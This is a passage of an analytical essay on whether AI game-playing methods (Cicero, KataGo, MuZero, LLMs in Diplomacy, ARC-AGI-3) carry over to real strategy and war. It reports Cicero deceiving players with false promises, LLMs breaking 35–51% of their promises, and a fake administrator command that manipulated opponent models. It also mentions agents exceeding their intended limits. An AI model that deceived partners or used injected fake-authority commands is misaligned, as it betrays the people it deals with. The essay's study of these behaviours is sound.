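The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in Ataraxos's formula. Suppose the human records suggest a 90% chance that England will withdraw as promised, but attacking would be worth 0.1 more to England than withdrawing. If everyone else's play stays the same, the planner's estimate of the chance of an attack is 12% when λ is 0.5, 45% when λ is 0.05 and 94% when λ is 0.02. A larger λ therefore gives more weight to human habit and less to self-interest. Cicero uses a small λ of 0.003 for its own orders, which lets it depart from human habits that are bad play.

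The expected results come from another network, which learned by playing against copies of itself (self-play). The same kind of penalty kept the copies close to human play, so they would not develop private conventions. The copies did not talk during these games, because simulating the conversations would have taken too much computation.

Next Cicero chooses the planned orders, called intents, that a message should reflect. For a message to Italy, these are Cicero's own orders for the turn and whichever of Italy's plausible orders would help Cicero most. If Cicero wants to enter Bulgaria with Italy's support, the language model writes a message asking for that support. To teach the language model to match messages to orders, the researchers had another model label each message in the archive with the orders it implied. They trained the labelling model on exchanges in which the players did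 not seem to be lying.

Finally, Cicero filters the draft messages. Sixteen classifiers detect nonsense, and they caught 83% of it in a small test. Another filter removes messages that don't fit the intents. A third estimates how the other players would respond and removes messages that would make Cicero's planned orders less valuable, such as one that reveals an attack to its victim.

Cicero replans whenever it sends or receives a message. In one example, Cicero plays France and proposes to England that they stop fighting. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will retreat, and withdraws its own fleet. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts an attack and strikes first. If England agrees only on the condition that France leave two territories, Cicero keeps its armies where they are, because withdrawing would leave it too exposed.

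Diplomacy experts rated unfiltered messages that the model wrote for 126 situations. They found 87% consistent with the board, compared with 62% for a language model that was given neither the board nor the intents. They judged only 37% notably better than an average player's messages.

### Forty games in an online league

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in a webDiplomacy league against 82 people. It scored 25.8% on average and its opponents scored 12.4%, where an equal share among seven players would be 14.3%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

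These results show play at the level of a strong human, not superhuman play, and Bakhtin and colleagues claim only human-level performance. Outscoring the league's average player two to one falls well short of reliably beating the world's best players, and even within the league one regular player ranked higher.

The conditions probably helped Cicero as well. Each negotiation period lasted five minutes, too short for the detailed bargaining people do in slower games. The researchers suspect that this time pressure made Cicero's occasional contradictory messages harder to notice. Usernames were hidden during play, so nobody could hold a grudge from an earlier game or study a particular opponent's habits. Players also did not know a program was taking part, and only one mentioned a suspicion, in a chat after a game.

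### Did it win by persuasion or by tactics?

If Cicero won by persuading people, it would be evidence that AI can master a skill that matters in nearly every real conflict. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) draw a similar conclusion from the game record in *AI Finds A Way*, writing that reinforcement learning can master "even natural-language negotiation". Cicero is weak support for this because reinforcement learning trained only its planner, and its language model learned to write by imitating people.

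In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested Cicero's moves and messages separately. They ran 24 games with two to four human players each and copies of Cicero in the remaining places. Each negotiation period lasted ten minutes. The researchers recruited the players from Diplomacy forums and paid them, and the players knew they would face a program.

A copy of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, which the researchers take as strong evidence of superhuman strategy. But Cicero held 99 of the 168 places, so it would have won about 14 games if every player had been equally good. With equally good players, it would win 20 or more games in only about one in a hundred such experiments, so Cicero was very likely better than these opponents. The result still falls far short of showing that it could beat the best players in an ordinary game with six people and one program.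 The copies may also have predicted each other more easily than people could predict them.

To measure persuasion, the researchers had people enter their planned orders before talks began, and took Cicero's planned orders from its records. An attempt counted as successful if the recipient then made a suggested move that was not in their original plan. People and Cicero both tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts on other people, and Cicero in 10.9%.

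These figures come from an automatic detector. About 81% of the persuasions it reported were real, and it missed about 28% of those that occurred. The comparison is also flawed because people became quite good at telling which players were copies of Cicero. They may have ignored its suggestions because they distrusted a machine, not because the messages were poor. Cicero may have been more persuasive in the 2022 league, where nobody was on guard.

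In a further experiment, the researchers had seven copies of Cicero play each other 180 times and let three of them send messages. Some of these wrote normally, some could discuss only moves, and some sent random messages from old games. The most helpful kind of messaging gained a copy only about 0.2 supply centres, and the true effect could easily have been zero. Playing France instead of Russia gained it 2.8 centres. This shows the planner gains little from messages when it plays copies of itself. The experiment is less informative about games with people, who may well gang up on a neighbour who never speaks.

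In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label eight tactics, such as reasoning, compliments and apologies, in messages from webDiplomacy games. Human players who used any of these tactics tended to gain more supply centres that game year. The link was strongest for discussing concrete moves, with a correlation of 0.24, followed by building rapport at 0.20. These correlations are modest and do not prove that talking caused the gains, because a player whose position is improving also has more to offer and discuss.

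In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), Jonathan May, who worked on the study of Cicero's games, says the program plays well because it was trained on a great deal of Diplomacy and can choose good moves, but that it struggles to be convincing. The evidence mostly supports this, though choosing moves in Diplomacy takes some social skill, since a player who can predict which neighbour will keep a promise has an advantage without saying anything. Cicero learned to make such predictions from records of more than 100,000 human games.

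### The dispute over deception

Meta presented Cicero as an honest player. The *Science* paper describes it as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", and one of its developers wrote that it would never intentionally backstab. Park, Goldstein and colleagues dispute both claims in *AI Deception* (2023). They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in order to achieve something other than the truth, so a system can deceive without having beliefs or intentions of its own.

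Their main example is a game in which Cicero played France. Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. In the same game, it agreed to a demilitarised zone with England and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another game, a technical fault took Cicero offline for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

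Meta's team had already responded in a public question session on Reddit in December 2022. Posting as MetaAI_Official, the team wrote that Cicero does not always do what it has discussed with a player because it may change its mind, but that it does not intentionally lie. A change of mind could explain the demilitarised zone but, as Park and colleagues point out, not the North Sea, where Cicero had agreed on the attack before it made the promise.

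Cicero's design suggests a different explanation. Its messages reflected its real plans only for the current turn. For later turns, the intents came from a model that imitated people, who often promise help they never give. Cicero could therefore promise to defend England without having planned either to keep the promise or to break it. The planner also did not model how messages would affect relationships over the rest of the game, so it is unlikely to have calculated that a false alliance would help later. But the third filter removed messages that would spoil a planned attack, so honest warnings were less likely to get through than friendly reassurances, and a victim would have been deceived whether or not Cicero had planned the deception.

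These examples show that Cicero could deceive, but not how often it did. Wongkamjan and colleagues found that in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, and 1.5% of people's messages to each other, the sender committed to a move and then did not make it. These figures are rough, because about half of the cases their detector flagged were false alarms and it could not recognise a false promise of alliance that named no particular move. Still, they do not support the idea that Cicero won by lying more than its opponents did.

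People suspected Cicero of lying more often than they suspected each other. They marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people. They also lied to Cicero more often. They marked 273 of their roughly 5,150 messages to it (5.3%) as deliberate lies, compared with 45 of about 2,280 to other people (2.0%). A program that people recognise as a machine may therefore be at a disadvantage in any contest that depends on alliances, even if it plans well.

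When the deception claims reached the press again in 2024, Meta told the New York Post that its models were "trained solely to play the game Diplomacy", according to a Futurism article reposted by the blog Prophecy Update (2024). Meta did not deny the deception in this reply, but in effect claimed that the system would not transfer to other settings. That is surely correct for Cicero, because its planner can handle only Diplomacy orders. The reply leaves open whether the same method would produce deception in a program built for some other negotiation.

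### General language models at the board

Cicero needed a large archive of human games and a planner built for Diplomacy. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) showed that general language models can play complete games without either. Their software describes the board in text, lists each unit's legal moves and nearest enemies, and passes messages between the players. The models then negotiate and give orders without game-specific training.

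In the main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a fairly small model with 24 billion parameters. Each turn had three rounds of negotiation, and games stopped in the game year 1925 if nobody had won by then. The score rewarded survival, supply centres and early wins.

| Model playing France | Average score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 |
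| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 |

Larger models generally did better, but the differences among the top models are too small to rank them. No people took part, so the scores can't be used to compare the models with human players or Cicero. The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid, which would be a high error rate even for a human beginner. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do much better.

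The prompt made a large difference. At first, Mistral Small ordered its units to stay in place 58.9% of the time. After the researchers rewrote the prompt to demand constant attack, this fell to 24.1%. Devstral-Small, playing France with the same aggressive prompt, won nine games out of ten, up from three. The models evidently had some ability that they did not use unless told to. But the researchers had to notice the passivity and rewrite the prompt, so part of the strategic judgement in the later games came from them.

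Negotiation seems to have narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker players. When players could exchange messages, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by only 0.65 points, which could easily be chance. Without messages, its lead rose to 3.1 points, which is probably a real difference. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it less likely to take their territory.

The researchers also used another language model to judge whether models kept their promises. Over eight games each, four models broke between 35% and 51% of their promises. They broke promises of support most often, about two thirds to three quarters of the time, and promises to stay neutral least often. The researchers see this as a sign that models understand which promises would restrict them most. Another possible reason is that support orders are the hardest to write correctly. The judge counted a failure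 to act as a broken promise, so some of the broken promises were probably mistakes.

In a separate persuasion test, a model had one round of talks to win over players that all regarded it as an enemy. Each player was a copy of Mistral Small. Appeals to reason, fairness and empathy achieved very little. Lies improved a player's attitude in 11% of attempts, and messages containing a fake administrator's command to obey did so in 31%. The fake command exploited a weakness of language models that human negotiators do not have.

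A newer experiment suggests that the number of sides affects how language models play even without Diplomacy's map and rules. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports 320 simulated conflicts between copies of four models. War broke out in 65% of the basic games and in 81.3% of those with additional actors. Letting the models communicate made war less likely. When they knew that the game would last exactly ten periods, every game ended in war. Game theory predicts much the same, because nobody can punish a betrayal in the last round, which makes cooperation in the round before it less worthwhile, and so on back to the start. The models played only each other, so the war rates don't show how well they would do against people.

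## Closed rules and situations nobody has listed

In 332 BC Alexander the Great besieged Tyre, a walled city on an island just off the coast of what is now Lebanon. He had few ships, so he built a causeway from the mainland. The Tyrians packed a ship with fuel, set it alight and ran it into his siege towers. Alexander then gained the fleets of several neighbouring cities and Cyprus, and Tyre fell about seven months into the siege. During that siege the two sides changed the terrain, improvised a weapon and brought in new parties.

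A chess player cannot do any of this, because the rules define every legal move and the position that results. Premise 3 holds that the methods behind the game victories, or their successors, can produce strategic ability where rules and goals are open. One objection is that these methods depend on complete rules, because search and self-play cover only moves that somebody has defined. If a siege simulator left out causeways, a program trained in it would not learn to build or expect one, however many sieges it played.

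### Small worlds and large ones

The statistician Leonard Savage drew this distinction in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). His example is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. If we leave out the option of throwing the sixth egg away, the cook's problem fits into a small table.

| | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette |
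| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |

Suppose the cook values the results in the top row at 10 and 0 and those in the bottom row at 9 and 7, and *p* is the chance that the egg is rotten. The bowl is worth 10 − 10*p* on average and the saucer 9 − 2*p*, so the cook should use the bowl only if *p* is below one in eight. The calculation is simple because the table lists everything that can happen.

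Savage called a problem of this kind a small world, and later writers use "large world" for a situation in which nobody can complete the table. He thought it ridiculous to apply his method to everything, and said that nobody could plan a picnic or even play chess by it. No set of rules generates everything that might happen at a picnic. Chess does have such rules, and although its full table is too long to write out, a program can generate any part it needs and estimate the rest.

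Chess is therefore a small world, despite its vast number of positions. So are poker and Stratego, because every hidden card or piece comes from a known set. The success of Stratego programs shows that they can handle an enormous number of known possibilities, but not that they can handle one nobody has listed.

### Hunter and Bowen on the logic of command

In *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, Hunter and Bowen (2023) base this objection on logic. They argue that commanders in war need abduction, which means inferring an explanation for what they observe, while machine learning relies on induction, which means generalizing from past cases. They conclude that because induction cannot replace abduction, more data and computing power will not make AI very useful in tactical or strategic command.

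On the night of 2 January 1777, during the American War of Independence, George Washington's army faced a larger British force at Trenton. Washington left his campfires burning, marched around the British in the dark and attacked Princeton the next morning. Fires at night had nearly always meant that an army was in camp, so by induction Washington's army was still there. To see through the trick, the British commander, Charles Cornwallis, needed to think of another explanation for the fires.

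Probability theory doesn't help with that step. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update beliefs, multiplies the prior probability of each explanation by how well that explanation predicts the evidence, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose Cornwallis gives a 90% chance that the Americans are in camp and a 10% chance that they have retreated south. Fires are certain if they are in camp and half as likely if they have retreated, so seeing fires raises the first figure to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.05), or about 95%. An explanation missing from his list has in effect a prior probability of zero, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero, so no evidence can raise it.

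*Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, retells an old, apocryphal story about the Vietnam War. Officials load a computer with all their data on the war, ask when the United States will win, and come back after the weekend to the answer "You won in 1965". Real calculations can go wrong in the same way when the data leave out what matters.

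Commanders almost certainly need abduction, but the premise that machine learning can't supply it is weaker. The way a program was trained doesn't determine what kind of reasoning it can do afterwards. AlphaZero learned its estimates from past games, which is induction, but it works out the consequences of a move from the rules of chess, which is deduction. Experiments would have to show whether a network trained on text can also produce good explanations, as abduction requires.

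Hunter and Bowen also limit their argument to "narrow" AI. In a note, they describe general AI as existing only in science fiction, with no known research programme that could lead to it. Their argument therefore applies poorly to language models, which can propose explanations for almost any situation described to them. If asked why an army might leave its fires burning, such a model can suggest that the fires are a decoy. This proves little, because the trick appears in many books, and a better test would use situations that no book describes.

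The biggest hurdle that Hunter and Bowen identify is undecidability, which means that for some questions no general procedure can always give the right answer. They cite *Magic: The Gathering Is Turing Complete* (Churchill et al., 2019), which shows how to set up a position in the trading card game, using tournament-legal cards, that carries out the steps of a computer program. The winner depends on whether that program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine this for every program. So no general procedure can determine the winner of every game of Magic, even when neither player has a real choice left.

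Magic has complete written rules, so the result shows that complete rules don't always make consequences calculable. This limit does little to distinguish people from machines, since people have no general procedure for calculating the consequences either. A strong Magic player doesn't need one, because winning a tournament only requires making better decisions than the opponents in the positions that come up.

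Researchers at the US Army War College make a more modest case against handing command to machines, one that does not assume machines are incapable of abduction. *From Reliability to Fit* notes that armies usually trust a system once it gives accurate and repeatable results under its expected conditions of use. That test works for a program that identifies enemy vehicles, because people can check its answers and retrain it. Plans and intelligence assessments written by a language model are much harder to check. According to the foreword to Pfaff's *Fighting with Data* (2026), the advantage will come from combinations of people and machines that expose uncertainty and adapt more effectively than the enemy, rather than from replacing human judgement with faster computation.

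### How amateurs came to beat a superhuman Go program

Even in a game with fixed rules, a program can face situations its training did not prepare it for. Self-play covers only the positions that copies of the program tend to reach, and an opponent may steer the game into others.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such positions in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play and searches ahead, much like AlphaZero. The researchers trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker had to follow the ordinary rules of Go. It could use KataGo's network to evaluate any position, but had no access to the network's internal settings.

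The training differed from self-play in two ways. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so it did not learn to imitate KataGo. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a self-play program uses its own network for both players' moves. The researchers first trained the attacker against early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones as it improved.

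The attacker first won by getting KataGo to pass too soon. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed in positions where it lost under the scoring rules. The attacker won 99.9% of games this way against KataGo without search, and training the attacker took only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then programmed KataGo not to pass when passing could change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

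Researchers trained a new attacker against the repaired KataGo, and it found a deeper flaw. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around some of the attacker's own, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

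The amount of search made surprisingly little difference. Go programmers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already well above the level of the best human players, yet the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. At ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

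The attacker beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo in an ordinary game. This is evidence that the attacker wins by exploiting a particular weakness in KataGo rather than by playing better Go.

People can exploit the same weakness. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who co-wrote the paper, studied records of the attacker's games and then played without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reports a score of 14 wins in 15 games. Other people have since used the attack against several other leading Go programs.

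### Attempts to close the gap

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of its games against an updated KataGo using 4,096 visits per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was newer versions of KataGo that had trained on many more ring positions. The second was a nine-round arms race in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which evaluates the board by combining information from small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts directly. The new program won two of three games against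 professionals.

Two of the three defences involved training on attacks. These two stopped most attacks the defender had already faced, but none of the three stopped newly trained attackers.

| Defender | Attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo of December 2023 | Newly found "gift" trick | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo of May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Last attacker in the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
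| Defender after nine rounds | Ring attack by a fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift trick, which involves no ring, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones. It plays as if it could recapture, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids that. KataGo's network receives information about this rule, so a program can misjudge a situation even when the rule that produces it is fully written down.

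The defences did make attacks harder. The fresh attacker in the table won only 4% of games when the defender used 4,096 visits. The team's summary, *Beyond the Board*, reports that a ring attack against the December 2023 version won 65% of games at 4,096 visits but 27% at 65,536. The most recent network tested dates from May 2024, and later versions may be harder to beat. Tseng and colleagues suggest training on a much wider variety of attacks, changing the defender while it is under attack, or using methods such as the one behind DeepNash.

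Part of the explanation is that KataGo's self-play only approximates an equilibrium strategy, meaning one that no opponent could exploit. The approximation can be good enough to beat every professional and still be poor in positions that strong players seldom reach. Average results against strong opponents are very weak evidence of how well the program plays in those positions.

For premise 4, the KataGo attacks show that superhuman average play can leave gaps that a weaker opponent can use, but not that people would find such gaps in time. Players had used KataGo widely since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring weakness before. Finding it took the equivalent of 2,223 days of computing on one graphics processor and unlimited practice against a frozen copy of KataGo. Few people in a real conflict would have such a copy of their opponent, and an opponent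 who noticed the trick could retrain against it using few resources. Pim Niemeijer had three weeks to find such a gap in Ataraxos, and he won only one game in twenty.

On the other hand, people in a conflict could use computers to search for weaknesses too, and they may not need a copy of the actual opponent. The attacker that trained only on KataGo won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, another superhuman program, and people who had learned the attack did far better. Military training systems may have similar gaps. Hunter and Bowen cite the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who point out that a simpler threat fooled a simulated dogfighting program that had adapted to complex ones.

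### MuZero and learning the rules by playing

DeepMind's MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2020, weakens the claim that these methods need someone to supply the rules. AlphaZero uses a simulator to compute the position that follows each move, while MuZero looks ahead with a model it learned from experience. One part of its network turns observations into an internal summary, another predicts how a move will change that summary and what reward will follow, and a third suggests good moves and estimates the final result. The summary needs to include only the information MuZero uses for its predictions, not the whole board.

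MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and set a new record across 57 Atari games. But these games still had fixed rules, and a simulator enforced them, supplied the legal moves in the actual position and reported the score. MuZero also needed about 20 billion frames of experience for each Atari game in the main experiment, which is more than ten years of continuous play. A general would have to make decisions in a war long before getting that much experience of it.

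### ARC-AGI-3, where neither rules nor goal are stated

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games that tests whether an AI system can learn unfamiliar rules from much less experience. The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by François Chollet, made it. Each turn, the player sees one or more grids of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of available inputs, such as directions, clicks or undo. According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), nobody tells the player what the objects are, what the inputs do to them or what completes a level.

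The benchmark's designers tried to make memorized knowledge useless. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, the games are designed not to resemble existing ones and rely only on "core knowledge", basic ideas such as objects and number that people acquire very early in life. Each game has at least six levels. The first lets the player discover the basic interaction, and later ones combine it with further mechanics instead of just getting larger. People can solve each game in about 20 minutes or less.

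A system earns credit only for levels it completes, and loses some of that credit if it takes more actions than people did. Blind trial and error therefore scores badly. When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%, as rescored in April. In September, OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on ARC Prize's Standard harness.

A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. It controls what information the model keeps from one turn to the next and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a score of 99.9% on a harness called the Provider Adapter, which differs from the Standard harness mainly in memory. On the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories so that the model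 can keep using them.

| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The 99.9% is a real result, but it isn't comparable with earlier scores from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared it with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the comparison mixed an improvement in the model with an improvement in its memory. On the same harness as Sol, Astra scored 62.7%. Memory alone can make a large difference. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Sol completed all six levels of one game with retained reasoning and condensed histories, though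 no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness.

The Provider Adapter score still matters in practice, since a real opponent would use the best memory available. On that harness at the maximum setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who calls this "effectively reaching human parity". Beating the baseline does not amount to superhuman play, because the baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level, drawn from about 500 members of the public.

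Astra's working notes are directly relevant to Hunter and Bowen's premise. As it played, it wrote down rules, positions and unfinished plans in a compact notation of its own. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote a program to find routes in a maze game. When moving guards and fighting appeared, it wrote programs for those too, and another that checked its predictions against what happened on the screen.

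Astra proposed an explanation for unfamiliar events, tested it and extended it when something new appeared, which is abduction in any practical sense. People also build new explanations from old ideas, so this would still be abduction even if the network was only recombining patterns from its training. If what Astra did counts as "inductive", then calling machines inductive doesn't explain why they couldn't do the same in command. Abduction about coloured blocks is still much easier than abduction about an enemy.

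### From hidden rules to rules that change

An ARC-AGI-3 game is a small world for its designer, who can list every possible situation and what each action would lead to. It starts as something like a large world for the player, who doesn't have that list but can discover it by exploring carefully. In a war nobody has a complete list, and the other side can create a new situation after a commander has finished studying the known ones.

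ARC Prize describes the games as having "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals". The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so one experiment can settle a question. The player can see which inputs are available, and the designers have made sure that a solution exists and that a person can find it quickly. A wasted move lowers the score only a little, while a general who attacks to learn how an enemy will respond may lose an army. The guards in the maze follow fixed routines and don't study Astra to mislead it, the way Washington misled Cornwallis.

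Astra's results therefore show that AI can plan without being given the rules. They don't show how well it would do against an opponent who invents moves. ARC Prize saw no sign that Astra tried to break out of the restricted environment where it ran code. But agents in other tests have acted outside the limits their designers intended, which is closer to inventing a move than anything an agent does inside a puzzle.

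People do not have a complete list of possible moves either. The objection favors human strategists only if they are better than machines at inventing or anticipating unlisted moves. People have sometimes succeeded at this, as when the Tyrians thought of the fire ship, and sometimes failed, as when Cornwallis failed to anticipate the night march. A fair comparison would put people and AI systems in the same unfamiliar conflict and let both improvise. ARC Prize says it is exploring how to evaluate "open-ended innovation", but a benchmark needs criteria for success, which are hard to write before anyone knows what the players will invent.

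## Fixed objectives and goals that have to be chosen

Chess players do not have to decide what they are trying to achieve, because the rules make checkmate the goal. A government at war has to decide whether it wants territory, a new regime in the other country or just an end to the fighting, and how many lives each is worth. It may also have to settle for less if the war goes badly. Political parties and companies face similar choices.

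Another objection to premise 3 is therefore that the methods behind the game victories need someone to make these choices beforehand and turn them into a score. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes AI agents in general as systems that developers build to achieve a given objective, such as maximizing the chance of winning at Go. The objection would hold even if somebody could list every possible move in a war, since people could still disagree about which ending was best.

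### How the final result trains earlier moves

AlphaZero receives no score during a game of chess, so it has to correct its estimates for all the earlier positions using only the final result. A single game can make some estimates worse, because the winner usually made some bad moves too. Over many games these errors average out, since a bad move is more likely than a good one to have been played in a lost game.

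Suppose one move in a certain position wins 52% of the time and another wins 50%. After 100 games with each move, luck could easily hide the difference. It takes about 5,000 games with each for the difference to reach twice its standard error. In practice the network needs far fewer games from any one position, because it also learns from similar positions.

The final result of a game also makes different kinds of advantage comparable. Chess teachers tell beginners that a queen is worth about nine pawns, but AlphaZero started without any such values. It learned how much a queen or a safe king was worth from how often each led to a win.

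Suppose a country loses 5,000 soldiers, gains a province and offends an ally. Training software can't label the decisions that led to this outcome as good or bad until someone has decided how many lives and how much goodwill the province is worth. If the government later decides that the ally mattered more, the labels will have to be revised.

Even when everyone agrees on what success means, it is hard to judge a decision from a single result. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, gives the example of a general who claims a 70% chance of winning a battle and then loses. The general may have judged badly or just been unlucky. The usual solution is to evaluate many such judgments together, which is much easier for a program with millions of practice games than for a general.

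### Cheap prediction and scarce judgment

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, use economics to argue that AI will make people more important in war. They had set out most of the reasoning in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020). It has five steps:

1. Machine learning makes prediction cheap, where prediction means filling in missing information.
2. A decision also requires data, action and judgment, which means deciding how good or bad each outcome would be.
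3. When something becomes cheaper, whatever people use along with it becomes more valuable, as cheap bread increases the demand for butter.
4. Cheap prediction therefore makes good data and clear judgment more valuable.
5. War is short of both.

*Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, which summarizes the argument for The National Interest, uses an umbrella to illustrate judgment. A machine can predict rain, but a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth the trouble of carrying an umbrella. Suppose the chance of rain is 30% and carrying the umbrella causes one unit of annoyance. Someone who would lose two units by getting wet should leave it at home, because the expected loss is only 0.6 units. Someone carrying a manuscript, who would lose 20 units, should take it, because the expected loss is 6.

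The same example shows a weakness in step 4. If the forecast were perfect, both people would take the umbrella on wet days and leave it on dry ones, and exactly how much each dislikes getting wet would no longer matter. Better prediction can therefore reduce the need for judgment, but only when people agree on which outcome is worse. If a perfect forecast showed that attacking a city would capture it but kill 10,000 people, people could still disagree about whether to attack.

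Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb develop an economic model of the same idea and find that prediction and judgment make each other more valuable only if judgment is not too difficult. Goldfarb and Lindsay call judgment in war notoriously difficult, so step 4 may fail in the cases they care about most. That failure would not help the argument from games, because better predictions would then be worth less too.

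Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by how much data is available and how hard the judgment is.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Defined judgment | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as when a weapon picks the wrong target |
| Difficult judgment | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

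The games that AI has mastered belong in the top left of this table, because self-play supplies the data and the rules define the judgment. Goldfarb and Lindsay treat victory at Go as a success of prediction. This understates what Go programs do, since they also search and choose their own moves, but the main point holds because the people who made the rules of Go had already decided what counts as winning.

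Goldfarb and Lindsay expect commerce to suit AI better than war does. Firms such as Amazon and FedEx operate among stable institutions, have invested in collecting data and have chosen carefully what to predict. An army works in much less orderly conditions, against an enemy with every reason to degrade its data and judgment. If AI becomes good at solving a problem, they write, a clever enemy will try to change the problem, perhaps by spreading false information, attacking an alliance or making the use of force look illegitimate. They therefore expect wars involving AI to be longer and less decisive than many people predict.

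The conclusion that human judgment becomes more important does not imply that this judgment is good. The argument also applies mainly to AI acting alone. An army whose officers set the aims and whose software does most of the rest could still defeat an army without such software.

### The body count in Vietnam

In a conventional war, an army can usually judge its progress by how far the front has moved. Territory meant much less in Vietnam, so American commanders counted enemy dead instead. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* links this practice to Robert McNamara, the defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, who brought statistical management methods from the Ford Motor Company.

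The count mattered because American forces aimed to kill, capture or deter more soldiers than North Vietnam could or would send south, according to War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs. Once they passed this "crossover point", the enemy's army would shrink.

Suppose the enemy loses 10,000 soldiers a month and can replace 8,000, so its army shrinks by 2,000 a month. If its leaders then find 3,000 more recruits a month, the army grows by 1,000 a month, even though the body count is as high as before.

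Units in Vietnam exaggerated the number they had killed to please their superiors. But War on the Rocks estimates that the totals were off by no more than 15 to 20%, partly because most of the counted dead were killed by artillery and bombing, which were assessed more cautiously. The greater problem was that North Vietnam's losses did not show how many more it would accept. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state for most of the war, later admitted that he had underestimated the North's determination, and put its dead at over 700,000.

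A fall in fighting was just as hard to interpret. The enemy might have been too weak to fight or waiting for a better moment, as HistoryNet explains in a review of a book by the historian Gregory Daddis. The army kept collecting figures that were easy to get, such as shells fired and ambushes set, whether or not they measured progress.

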